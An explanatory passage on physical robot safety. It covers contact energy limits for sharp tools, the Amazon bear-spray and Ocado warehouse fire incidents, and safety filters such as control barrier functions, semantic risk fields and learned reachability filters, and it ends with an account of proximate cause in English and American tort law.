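Data from living people is limited to pain. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) quotes pain thresholds from *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* for impacts on the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder. The 75th-percentile threshold was about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder, so the wedge reached it at about 60% of the force. This confirms that shape matters in humans too, but it does not show how much force breaks human skin.

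### Adding shape to the rule

A cut from a held screwdriver is still a contact injury. The tip has to reach the skin with enough energy to break it, and a controller can calculate the arm's energy from its speed and effective mass before contact. Force is less useful, because the 2026 tests showed no interpretable pattern linking the measured forces to the injuries. An energy limit that gets stricter for sharper shapes can therefore prevent the arm from driving the tool into someone's hand hard enough to cut it, and the robot does not have to predict anything that happens after contact.

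Thumm and colleagues set such limits. The table shows their values for a hand, with the speed each one allows for an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms:

| Shape touching the hand | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.16 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.00 m/s) |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.67 m/s) |

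In the right-hand column, the energy limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the blunt limits come from the ISO standard, which is based on pain, and the others come from cuts in pig skin. An engineer who wants to prevent both pain and cuts should use whichever limit is lower.

The values for a trapped hand also rule out the common shortcut of relying on the industrial standard's reduced-speed mode of 0.25 metres per second, which is intended for blunt robots. At that speed, only an arm with an effective mass below about 0.64 kilograms would stay under the limit for a pointed corner. A Class I arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms would exceed it almost eightfold.

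To apply the limits, Thumm and colleagues built a safety filter, software that checks each proposed motion and alters or blocks it if it would lead to a state defined as unsafe. In every control cycle, the filter calculates everywhere the person and the robot could be during the next short motion and the braking that would follow it. If the two regions overlap, contact is possible, so the filter checks whether the robot could trap a body part against a table, a wall or another part of the arm. It treats trapping as possible only if the gap is small enough and the robot is moving towards the surface. If the arm's energy would exceed the limit for that kind of contact, the robot slows down along a braking path that the filter has already checked.

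The filter slowed the robot only slightly. The researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated a robot working beside them. With sharp tools, the robot covered 92.5% of the distance it would have covered unprotected. When the filter treated every possible contact as a trapped hand, the figure was 82.3%. A robot that always stopped before contact covered 59.2%, and one limited to 0.25 metres per second covered 38.5%. A real robot arm stayed within its limits in every collision test, which confirms that the filter enforces them, but any claim that the limits protect human skin still rests on the pig experiments.

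### What the robot has to know

To apply this rule, the robot needs data on the shape of what it holds, where the person is, and which surfaces could trap a hand. Thumm and colleagues tracked people with a motion-capture system and gave the filter a map of the surroundings. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that such guarantees are conditional on the models of contact and injury behind them.

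In a factory, an engineer can supply much of this in advance. The screwdriver is the same every day, and its shape is one entry in the robot's settings. The engineer can also use barriers or limit the arm's range to keep the screwdriver away from places where it could trap a hand. That leaves the easier case, in which the hand is free to move. For a robot that handles circuit boards, Kirschner and colleagues suggest putting these safeguards in place first and then using the injury data to set the speed.

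A household robot that picks up whatever it finds has to recognise each object. If it mistakes a pointed tool for a blunt one near a trapped hand, it will allow about 25 times too much energy, or five times too much speed. The safe default is to treat every unknown object as a pointed corner, but a robot that also could not track people would have to move at around 0.1 metres per second all the time. Robot hands with several fingers can also trap someone, and Pei found no standard that addresses their pinching and crushing hazards.

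Even with perfect recognition, the rule cannot prevent a cut when a worker swings a hand into a motionless robot's screwdriver. The force limits cannot prevent such a collision either. Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. A hand and forearm weighing 2.6 kilograms and moving at 1.6 metres per second carry about 3.3 joules, almost nine times the limit for contact between a pointed corner and a free hand. To prevent that injury, the robot would have to keep the tip covered or pointed away from people.

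## A punctured can of bear repellent

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged inside an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. According to NBC 10 Philadelphia's *OSHA to Investigate After Robot Punctures Bear Spray Can* (2018), 24 workers went to hospital and about 30 others received treatment at the warehouse. Most had difficulty breathing or a burning feeling in their throats or eyes. One woman was in critical condition at first, but officials expected her to leave hospital the next day. The 9-ounce (255-gram) can contained concentrated capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers hot.

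All of the reported symptoms came from the fumes that spread through part of the warehouse's third floor, not from contact with a machine.

The first explanation, reported in Asbury Park Press' *Bear spray incident at NJ Amazon warehouse shines light on safety record* (2018), was that the can had fallen off a shelf. Township spokesman John Nalbone later told ABC News that the official investigation had found that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" the can, as Youn (2018) reported in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*. Both accounts may be true. The Guardian's *Amazon robot sets off bear repellant, putting 24 workers in hospital* (2018), citing local media, reported that the can fell and the machine then punctured it. According to Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*, Amazon referred only to a "damaged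 aerosol can" and declined to comment on how it was damaged.

Nobody seems to have said publicly what kind of machine it was. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents involving automated systems, lists both the machine and its level of autonomy as unknown. It could have been a mobile robot, an arm or a conveyor with no AI in it. The accident is therefore poor evidence about how well AI handles dangerous goods, but it shows how much harm can follow when a machine damages one small object.

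The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened an inquiry that it expected to take up to six months. It does not appear to have published a finding on the cause. FastDOL's *Amazon.com Services Inc*, a page of federal enforcement records, lists one OSHA inspection at the Robbinsville site, on 15 February 2019, about ten weeks after the accident. The "follow-up" inspection ended with no violations or penalty, but the record does not mention the bear repellent.

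A second page, FastDOL's *Amazon Fulfillment Services*, covers the same site under another company name and lists, without dates, five inspections, three violations and $11,687 in penalties. Some of that total may predate the accident, since Nieto-Munoz (2018), in *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical*, mentions a $7,000 citation there in 2015 over record-keeping. Even if the February inspection was about the can, a clean result would mean only that the inspectors found no violation.

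### A small trigger and a large store

When a robot arm cuts someone with a screwdriver, the energy that breaks the skin comes from the arm. In Robbinsville, the machine only had to puncture the can's thin metal wall. The pressure that drove the repellent out and the chemical that made people ill were already in the can.

When a robot presses on a hand, less force means less injury, so a force limit that is 10% too high still gives most of the protection. A can, however, stays shut until something presses hard enough to pierce it, and then it may release everything inside. A machine that pressed twice as hard as necessary would have released the same 255 grams. A force limit therefore prevents the accident only if it is set below the piercing point.

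The force needed to pierce the can also varies. A sharp corner needs less force than a flat plate, and a can with a dent or a damaged valve may need hardly any. A robot could also puncture the can without pressing on it, by dropping it from shelf height. Lifting the 255-gram can takes about 2.5 newtons, far less than any limit for contact with people.

Amazon had seen similar accidents before. Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018) describes one in Haslet, Texas, in 2015, which public records attribute to a robot running over a can of bear repellent. Earlier in 2018, according to a worker at an Indiana warehouse, a can ruptured there after a person rather than a robot dropped it, apparently without hurting anyone. The worker suspected the packaging, a plastic clamshell that "pops open when you pick it up". Amazon confirmed both incidents and said their causes were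 different, but that it had no exact information about them.

### How hard it is to turn on a stove

Bear repellent is uncommon in homes, but many household objects release a lot of energy at a light touch. In the United States, accessibility rules require many controls to be easy to operate for people with limited strength or dexterity. Clause 309.4 of the federal accessibility standards sets the force needed to work a control at "5 pounds (22.2 N) maximum", as quoted in iDigHardware's *Understanding new accessibility requirements for doors* (2014).

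The clause applies to light switches, thermostats, taps and kitchen appliance controls in accessible spaces, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*. It exempts some controls, such as those that only maintenance staff use, and many private kitchens do not have to comply. But manufacturers sell appliances that meet it. KitchenAid lists the 5-pound maximum among the requirements for the controls on its accessible ranges.

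The industrial contact limits allow a robot to press on a trapped hand with 140 newtons, more than six times the maximum force that clause 309.4 allows a control to require. Even a Class I arm, which can exert at most 50 newtons, can press with more than twice that maximum. Either robot could turn on a burner or open a valve without coming near its limit.

The gap is much wider in energy than in force. Suppose turning a stove knob with a 2-centimetre radius takes 22 newtons of force at the rim. A quarter turn moves the rim about 3 centimetres, so the robot does roughly 0.7 joules of work. If a 2-kilowatt burner is then left on for an hour, it gives off 7.2 million joules, about ten million times as much.

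Accidents with ordinary stoves show that this is a practical problem. *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), covers about 1.12 million ranges with front knobs that people or pets could turn on by accident. Samsung had received more than 300 reports of accidental activation since 2013, and the ranges had been involved in about 250 fires and about 40 reported injuries, according to ABC News' *Samsung is recalling more than 1 million electric ranges*. Six months later, LG recalled about 500,000 ranges for the same hazard, according to CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025). A household robot could also turn on a burner by brushing against a knob.

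One answer is to make the control harder to operate. The US Access Board accepted this for petrol pumps. In the preamble to its *36 CFR Parts 1190 and 1191 ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines*, it says it exempted pump nozzles from the 5-pound limit on operating force because manufacturers said safety requirements effectively ruled out meeting that limit.

Samsung's newer knobs instead need a pinch before they will push in and turn, according to Tom's Guide's *Samsung recalls over 1 million electric ranges due to fire hazard*. This works well against paws and hips, but less well against a robot hand with fingers, which can pinch the knob deliberately when the robot has misunderstood an instruction. The design also conflicts with clause 309.4, which does not allow a control to require pinching.

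### Fires in robot warehouses

Robots also store energy in their batteries. In February 2019, a fire destroyed a warehouse in Andover, England, where the online grocer Ocado used more than 500 robots to pick groceries. The robots travelled on top of two storage grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high, which were not designed for people to enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) traces the fire to electrical arcing while one robot was charging. The arcing set fire to the robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019).

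A limit on how fast the robot moved or how hard it pushed would have made no difference, because the fault was in the charging. What turned it into a disaster was the fuel around the robot and a slow response:

- **01:41:** the fire starts, and the detection system fails to pick it up.
- **02:15:** an engineer sees the fire, and staff try to deal with it themselves.
- **02:26:** the sprinklers come on. Staff later turn them off for five minutes, and the fire grows significantly.
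- **About an hour after ignition:** staff call the fire service.

The fire, which started with an electrical fault in one charging unit, burned for four days and destroyed the building. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, and no staff or members of the public were injured, according to Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019). However, Sharecast News' *Ocado says fire at distribution center puts 400 jobs at risk* reports that nearby residents had to leave their homes because of fears that a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia might catch fire.

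Keeping people off the grids protected them from moving robots, but it did not help once the fire began. The fire authority describes the seat of the fire as impossible to access and surrounded by dense fuel. In traditional warehouses, aisles for forklift trucks separate the racks.

Ocado had another fire in July 2021, in Erith, on the edge of London. It began when three robots collided, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and no injuries were reported, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The fire took more than 13 hours to bring under control but damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the warehouse was working again within days.

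Limits on movement are more relevant at Erith. The robots might not have collided if they had kept farther apart or moved more slowly. A rule requiring either would protect people indirectly, but the contact limits for human hands and shoulders include no such rule.

The Andover fire, which began with an electrical fault at a charger, did far more damage than the Erith fire, which began when three robots collided. Ocado credits its fire containment measures at Erith, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. The company is describing its own success, and the two buildings may have differed in other ways. But the fire authority also blames much of the damage at Andover on late detection and the interrupted sprinklers, so both accounts suggest that what happens after ignition matters more than how the fire starts.

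### Robots that handle chemicals

Laboratory robots can cause severe harm through the same mechanism. Much of their work is physically gentle, such as moving small amounts of liquid between containers, opening lids and turning valves. The harm a mistake can do depends almost entirely on what the containers hold.

Alt and colleagues list a laboratory system that makes and releases hazardous compounds as a possible harm, but they describe no actual case. Unlike the bear repellent, the dangerous substance need not be in the building when the work starts, because the robot can produce it from ingredients that are each acceptable on their own. Inspecting every container as it arrives would not reveal the hazard, so somebody has to check the whole procedure before the robot runs it.

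Alt and colleagues also note that such a release could be deliberate or follow an instruction. A ventilated enclosure and small quantities limit the damage from a release whatever its cause, as long as the robot cannot open the enclosure or order more material. If it can do either, the protection depends on who may give it instructions and whether it refuses dangerous ones.

### Which remedies would have worked

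Lowering the force limit is the least promising remedy for Robbinsville. Nobody has published how hard the machine pressed on the can, so it is unclear whether a lower limit would have prevented the puncture. If a mobile robot ran over the can, as one reportedly did in Texas, limiting the force of its motors would not have reduced the load from its weight. A 100-kilogram robot standing on four wheels puts about 245 newtons on each wheel even when switched off.

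In a home, an engineer could set the limit below 22 newtons to keep a robot from turning on the stove. The robot would then struggle with other controls that people want it to use, and it could not lift anything much heavier than 2 kilograms. It might still turn on the stove, because 22 newtons is the most force that a compliant control may require, and many require less.

A list of banned objects would have done better. Bear repellent is easy to identify in a warehouse that tracks its stock, and Amazon had two earlier incidents to learn from. But the ban would have to cover the whole floor, because a rule about what a machine may pick up would not have helped if the can fell into that machine's path.

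A list also has to name the right property. 1X bars its household robot NEO from picking up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, but that rule would allow a can of bear repellent, which is cool, blunt and light. A list would not have saved the Andover warehouse either, because the fuel there included ordinary groceries and the robot's own lid. A household robot also has to work out what an unlabelled container holds, which requires software that reasons about objects.

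Amazon could also have kept the cans away from robots, in a separate room where people did the picking. That would have prevented the puncture if the official account is right, but not an accident like the one in Indiana, where a person reportedly dropped the can. A closed room with its own ventilation would help in both cases, because the fumes would reach the few people inside instead of 54 workers on an open floor. Most of the benefit would come from the walls and ventilation, so robots could work there too.

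Operators can sometimes reduce the amount of hazardous material on site. After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, and it added heat sensors and more smoke detectors to help staff find the next fire sooner. A laboratory can keep less of a toxic substance within a robot's reach. Like a force limit, a cap on quantity is easy to check in advance, and it reduces the harm whether a robot, a person or an electrical fault causes the accident. A cap would have done little in Robbinsville, where a single can sent 24 people to hospital. Amazon would have needed to use tougher packaging, keep the product in a sealed room or not stock it.

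## A cup of water carried over a laptop

A robot arm has to carry an open cup of water across a desk, and the shortest path runs directly above a laptop. A planner that checks only for collisions accepts this path because the arm touches nothing, but the water can ruin the laptop if it spills. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) uses this example to show why avoiding collisions is not enough.

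Tightening the usual limits does little to protect the laptop. A slower arm spills less often, but requiring more clearance may only raise the cup, and a spill would still land on the keyboard. Water falling from half a metre reaches the laptop in about a third of a second, and stopping the arm does not stop water that has already left the cup.

An engineer could put a lid on the cup or bar the arm from the space above the laptop, but a home contains too many pairs of objects to plan for each one. Researchers are therefore trying to make the robot's moment-by-moment rules depend on what the objects around it can do.

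### Keeping a number above zero

A safety filter, like the one that slowed the arm holding a screwdriver, corrects unsafe commands before they reach the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the current state x is safe and negative when it is not. The state can include the positions of the robot and nearby objects.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, use control barrier functions for robots that feed, bathe and groom people. In one of their rules, h is the distance between the robot and a person, minus the smallest distance allowed. The same form works for the cup. If d is the horizontal distance in metres between the cup and the laptop, and it must be at least 0.30, then h = d − 0.30.

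The filter also limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. Suppose α(h) = 2h, with time in seconds:

At d = 0.50 m, h = 0.20, so the cup may approach at up to 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 m/s.

At 0.35 metres the cup may approach at up to 0.10 metres per second, and at 0.30 metres it may not come any closer. Because h can shrink no faster than 2h per second, it stays at or above h(0)e^(−2t). This bound is never negative if the cup starts outside the forbidden zone, so the cup stays outside it.

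The filter changes each command as little as possible. If the task program commands 0.60 metres per second towards the laptop and 0.20 along its edge, the closest permitted command is 0.40 towards it and 0.20 along the edge. In Wu and colleagues' system, this calculation takes about 0.15 milliseconds, and less than 0.3 even with 1,000 rules.

A barrier function of this kind is still an action-level constraint, since the filter needs only current positions and speeds. The proof holds only if the arm moves as commanded and at least one permitted command exists. Wu and colleagues cap how far the filter may depart from the original command, so a badly wrong command could leave the filter with no permitted alternative. Most importantly, h must describe the real danger and be computed from correct positions.

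In their system, engineers write the hard rules, such as the minimum distance from people, and a language model writes soft rules to suit the situation. When the filter cannot satisfy all the rules, it may break a soft one for a penalty. A rule about water and laptops would be soft if the language model wrote it.

Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes. The share of the time that one arm satisfied all the rules, hard and soft, ranged from 65.9% when bathing someone in bed to 96.1% when feeding someone who was watching television. With perfect information about the surroundings from the simulator, the range was 73.5% to 100%. Perception errors therefore explain part of the shortfall, and some of the rest may come from soft rules that the filter was allowed to relax. Wu and colleagues write that they provide safety at the controller level, while the safety of the whole system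 depends on accurate perception.

### Putting a cost on the space above the laptop

Lee and colleagues get their rules from a foundation model, a large AI model with broad training. For each pair of a carried object and a nearby one, the model rates from 0 to 1 how bad it would be to hold the first object above the second, below it, and on each of its four sides. Water above a laptop should get a high rating. The model also estimates how quickly the danger fades with distance, typically over 3 to 20 centimetres on a tabletop.

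Software then divides the workspace into small cubes and calculates a risk for each one. The result is a semantic risk field, a map of where a particular object is dangerous to carry. The calculation allows for shelter. If a shelf covers the laptop, the shortest route through open air from the laptop to the cup has to go around the shelf, and the risk falls:

V = φ(Aw) × exp(−g²/2σ²), where A = e/g

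In this formula, w is the model's rating for the direction, σ sets how quickly the danger fades, e is the straight-line distance, and g is the distance through open air. The function φ rises very steeply as its input approaches 1, so the worst places get extremely high penalties.

In one test, the researchers chose a point 23 centimetres from the laptop and set w to 0.99999. A table over the laptop lengthened the route through the air to 39.5 centimetres, so A was 0.58. The risk value dropped from about 308,000 to 0.9. That drop seems too large for a spill, because water that lands on the table can run over the edge and follow much the same route around it that the software measured.

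The planner adds up the risk along each possible path and weighs it against ordinary factors such as path length. It still forbids collisions but only penalizes risk, so the arm can pass over the laptop if every other path scores worse overall.

Lee and colleagues compared this planner with one that only avoided collisions, in three simulated household scenes. To score the paths, they used separate risk maps that people had defined and the planner never saw. Each cell gives the result without the risk field, then with it:

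| Scene | Average risk | Highest risk | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass among fragile objects | 0.654 → 0.014 | 0.850 → 0.153 | 0.96 → 1.86 m |
| Cup of water near a laptop | 0.580 → 0.408 | 0.999 → 0.691 | 0.68 → 0.91 m |
| Banana near a hot stove | 0.275 → 0.014 | 0.361 → 0.083 | 1.45 → 1.75 m |

The laptop scene improved least. The researchers say this is because the human risk map extends broadly around the laptop, so even a detour passes through part of it. The scores measure only how much of the path runs through places that people consider risky, and do not count spills. The field depends on where the robot's hand is, but not on how full the cup is or how fast it is moving.

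These tests left out errors in recognising objects, because the simulator supplied the positions and the researchers assigned the labels. In a separate check, three AI models judged whether pairs were risky and agreed with human ratings in 27, 28 and 29 of 30 cases. All three misjudged the same pair, so a robot could not have caught that mistake by having one of these models check another. The scenes were also static, so the laptop never moved while the arm was moving.

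### Predicting a spill before it happens

Whether the water spills depends on how the robot tilts and jerks the cup, so a map of risky places does not prevent spills. To prevent them, a filter has to predict which movements will make the water come out.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced filters that learn this from camera images. Its main example is a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the closed end upwards, at some point the sweets are still in the bag but will fall out whatever the arm does next. A filter that intervenes only once sweets are visible on the table is therefore too late to prevent the spill.

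The method builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding such doomed states. Let ℓ(s) be a score that is negative when state s is a failure and positive otherwise. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions the robot could take. V(s) is the worst score the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V(s) is negative, the robot is certain to fail. The filter allows an action if the predicted next state has a value above a small safety margin, and otherwise replaces it with the safest action it knows.

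Calculating V requires a model of what each action leads to, and nobody has good equations for how sweets move in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a world model, a neural network that compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A second network learned from labelled images which latent states counted as spills. The training data included 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed deliberate spills.

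In a simulated test, the value gave a warning 14 steps before the network that recognises failures. An arm reached for a block between two others and knocked the other two over. The value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip, while the network flagged only step 28, when they had fallen.

The researchers then tried the filter on a real arm, using a controller that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only a single sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a better controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

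The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed on bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognised the new bags as similar but had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. A household robot would face this problem often, because two cups can look alike when one is full and the other nearly empty.

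Another limit of the training method is that a world model needs examples of failures in its training data to predict them. Researchers can easily spill sweets 150 times, but they can't collect 150 recordings of coffee scalding a child. For harms like that, they would need simulations or dummies, and the filter's accuracy would be limited by how realistic those were.

### Describing the rule in words

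The Skittles filter enforces one rule, and a new rule requires more training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that takes its rule as text, for example "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Like the Skittles filter, it learns a value function, but the value depends on the text as well as the camera images.

For these avoidance rules, the filter measures the distance from the named objects to the whole arm, including anything the arm is holding, so knocking over the wine bottle with a held block counts as a collision. Tabbara and colleagues also defined collisions more broadly, to include pushing one object into another, but they used that definition only to test whether AI models could recognise failures in images. The most accurate model missed nearly half of the failures, so the researchers trained the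 filter on exact distances from the simulator.

Even a perfect version of this filter would not protect the laptop from the water. The instruction "avoid the laptop" would keep the cup from touching it, but the arm could still carry the cup 30 centimetres above the laptop. The instruction changes which object the filter protects, but the filter still prevents only contact.

The researchers tested the filter in simulation on two tasks, with 50 scenes for each. In one task the arm moved a block to a target area, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. The program controlling the arm ignored the rule, so only the filter could prevent collisions.

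| Task and filter | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Moving a block, filter using cameras | 46% | 40% |
| Moving a block, filter given exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Wiping, no filter | 84% | 62% of dirt removed |
| Wiping, filter using cameras | 72% | 6% of dirt removed |
| Wiping, filter given exact positions | 48% | 9% of dirt removed |

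The filter made collisions rarer but left many more tasks unfinished. When the arm was moving a block, using exact positions did not reduce collisions at all, so poor vision cannot fully explain them. Recordings of the failures show other causes. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. The cameras also gave no depth information, so when the arm and a bottle overlapped in the picture, the filter could not tell whether they were touching.

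The filter did respond to its instructions. In a separate test of the block-moving task, the control program drove the arm towards one of two objects. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in training, it touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs.

Speed is another obstacle to using the filter on a real robot. The filter took about 220 milliseconds to choose an action, but the arm needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator paused during the delay, whereas a real cup would keep moving. A simpler version that switches straight to the safest action took about 43 milliseconds but completed fewer tasks in most of the tests. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee the robot will obey the rule.

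### Rules that depend on the past

Some actions are dangerous only because of what happened before them. A robot can safely pick up a clean plate and then raw chicken. If it touches the chicken first, the same grip on the plate can spread bacteria. A limit on the grip alone can't rule out the second case without also ruling out the first.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, wrote rules for such sequences in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually". Three of them read roughly as follows:

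- **Contamination:** after touching raw food, the robot must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised.
- **Release:** whenever the robot lets go of an object, the object must eventually come to rest.
- **Containment:** whenever the robot transfers a liquid or an object, it must eventually end up in the intended container.

Software converts each rule into a small state machine that updates 20 times per simulated second. For the contamination rule, the software records which surfaces are marked as contaminated. The mark can pass from raw meat to a chopping board and then to a plate, so the rule covers harm that spreads through several objects.

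SafeManip is a benchmark that checks recordings of simulated runs but does not block any actions. It uses exact data on positions and contacts that a real robot would not have. Huang and colleagues tested seven AI models that control robots, on 90 tasks in all. Five of the models attempted the 50 kitchen tasks, and each broke at least one rule in between 29% and 42% of its runs. Some of those runs still completed the task. The share of runs with a violation rose from 12% for the simplest kitchen tasks to 60% for the longest.

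The contamination results are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because many tasks begin with raw food already touching boards and plates, and the simulator offers no way to clean anything. A robot can therefore break the rule just by doing what the task requires. The containment rule is also checked indirectly. The simulator contains no water, so when a tap fills a cup, the software checks that the cup is upright and under the tap.

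A filter could enforce the contamination rule before each grasp, because it would need only a record of what the robot had touched. The release rule is harder to enforce in advance, because the filter would have to predict, before the gripper opens, whether the glass will come to rest or roll off the table. SafeManip instead waits up to five seconds after the release and records a violation if the object has not settled.

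### Which guarantees survive

The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence of safety. A control barrier function formally guarantees that h will not become negative if the conditions on the arm and its commands hold. That guarantee does not help if the software mistakes the laptop for a tray, as with the hot pan mistaken for a cold one.

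The learned filters have only empirical support. If the calculation were exact, reachability theory would guarantee that the robot does its best to avoid failure, but only within its own model of the world. Nakamura and colleagues write that their working system has no formal assurance, because the world model, failure labels and value function can all contain errors.

The learned filters also give less weight to failures that are further away. To make the value function learnable, the researchers multiply the influence of each later step by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. Suppose a state scores +1 while the water is in the cup and −1 once it has spilled, and a spill is now unavoidable but T steps away. The discounted value is

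V = (1 − γᵀ) − γᵀ = 1 − 2γᵀ

With γ = 0.99, this becomes positive once the spill is 69 or more steps away, or about three and a half seconds at 20 steps per second. A filter that blocked only negative values would therefore allow an action that guaranteed a spill four seconds later.

Engineers can extend this horizon by moving γ closer to 1 or requiring a larger safety margin. The filter then relies on predictions further into the future, where errors have had longer to build up. In a simpler test with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues limited each imagined drive to 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. The value function can connect these short stretches to cover a longer period, but it cannot include events that the world model never learned to represent.

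Suppose the robot carries the cup safely around the laptop, sets it down beside the keyboard and leaves. Half an hour later, the owner reaches for the mouse and knocks the cup over. At 20 steps per second, that is 36,000 steps after the robot let go, and the robot had no way to foresee the owner's movement. A rule against leaving open cups within 30 centimetres of a computer would have prevented this accident without any prediction. The robot could have applied the rule before opening its gripper if a person or a model had written it beforehand.

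## Proximate cause: how courts decide which indirect harms count

If a robot leaves a cup beside a laptop and the owner knocks the cup over, whether the robot's maker has to pay depends partly on proximate cause, the legal test of whether a harm is connected closely enough to wrongful conduct for the wrongdoer to be liable. Courts have argued about such connections for about three centuries, and English judges once sorted injuries much as a contact limit does.

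### The log and the squib

In eighteenth-century England, an injured person had to sue using the right form of action, a fixed procedure with its own rules, and could lose by picking the wrong one. Trespass covered injuries that came directly from the defendant's force. Harm that followed only as a consequence required an "action on the case".

In Reynolds v Clarke (1725), a dispute about a spout that sent rainwater into a neighbour's yard, a judge used the example of a log thrown into a road to distinguish direct from indirect harm. If the log hits a passer-by when it is thrown, the passer-by can sue in trespass. If the passer-by trips over it later, the injury is only a consequence of the throw and needs an action on the case. Similarly, a robot arm that bumps a worker causes direct harm, while a robot that leaves a cup beside a laptop causes indirect harm if the cup later spills.

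Scott v Shepherd (1773) tested the distinction. Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a crowded market house, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. A man named Willis threw it away to protect himself and the stall. It landed on the stall of Ryal, who threw it again to save his goods. It then hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. Scott sued Shepherd in trespass.

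Three of the four judges found for Scott. Chief Justice De Grey held that Willis and Ryal had acted out of necessity, so everything that happened until the squib burst was a continuation of Shepherd's throw. Blackstone dissented, reasoning that Shepherd's trespass ended when the squib came to rest on the first stall, and that Willis and Ryal were free agents who had given it a new motion. He concluded that Scott should have brought an action on the case.

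Justice Nares, in the majority, came closer to reasoning about foreseeability than Blackstone did in his dissent. Nares thought the throw unlawful because its natural and probable consequence was an injury to somebody. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on how American negligence law should treat AI, instead credits Blackstone's dissent with an early form of this reasoning.

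Blackstone thought that indirect injuries needed a different remedy from direct ones, the action on the case rather than trespass. A force limit, like trespass, covers only direct harm, so a robot with no other safeguard has no equivalent of the action on the case.

### From direct harm to foreseeable harm

In the nineteenth century, lawmakers in England and many American states abolished the old forms of action, but courts still needed some limit on how far liability for carelessness could extend.

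New York's highest court set an unusually simple limit on liability in Ryan v New York Central Railroad (1866). A railway engine set fire to the company's woodshed, and the fire spread to Ryan's house 130 feet (40 metres) away. The court refused to make the railway pay for the house. It reasoned that the loss of the shed was expected, but that the fire's spread depended on conditions such as the wind. For decades afterwards, New York courts limited recovery to the property that a fire reached first.

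Like a speed limit, this rule was easy to check but did not account for circumstances. It applied even in a dry wind, when anyone could have predicted that the second building would burn too. Most other American courts did not adopt it.

In Re Polemis (1921), the English Court of Appeal used directness as the limit on liability. It held that a person who acted carelessly had to pay for all the damage the act directly caused, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Workers unloading a ship in Casablanca had carelessly knocked a plank into the hold, where petrol had leaked from its containers. The plank made a spark that ignited the vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, although a falling plank might well have damaged the ship in some other way. The court held the company that had hired the ship liable for the whole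 loss.

The court reached the opposite result in Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad (1928). Two railway guards in New York helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which was wrapped in newspaper and contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded when the package fell. The shock knocked over scales many feet away, and they injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting on the platform.

The court ruled against her by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo wrote that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the package, but nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, so they had breached no duty to her. Judge Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the public at large. He treated the case as a question of proximate cause, which he described as a practical judgement about where to stop tracing consequences. American lawyers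 still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs mainly under duty or under cause.

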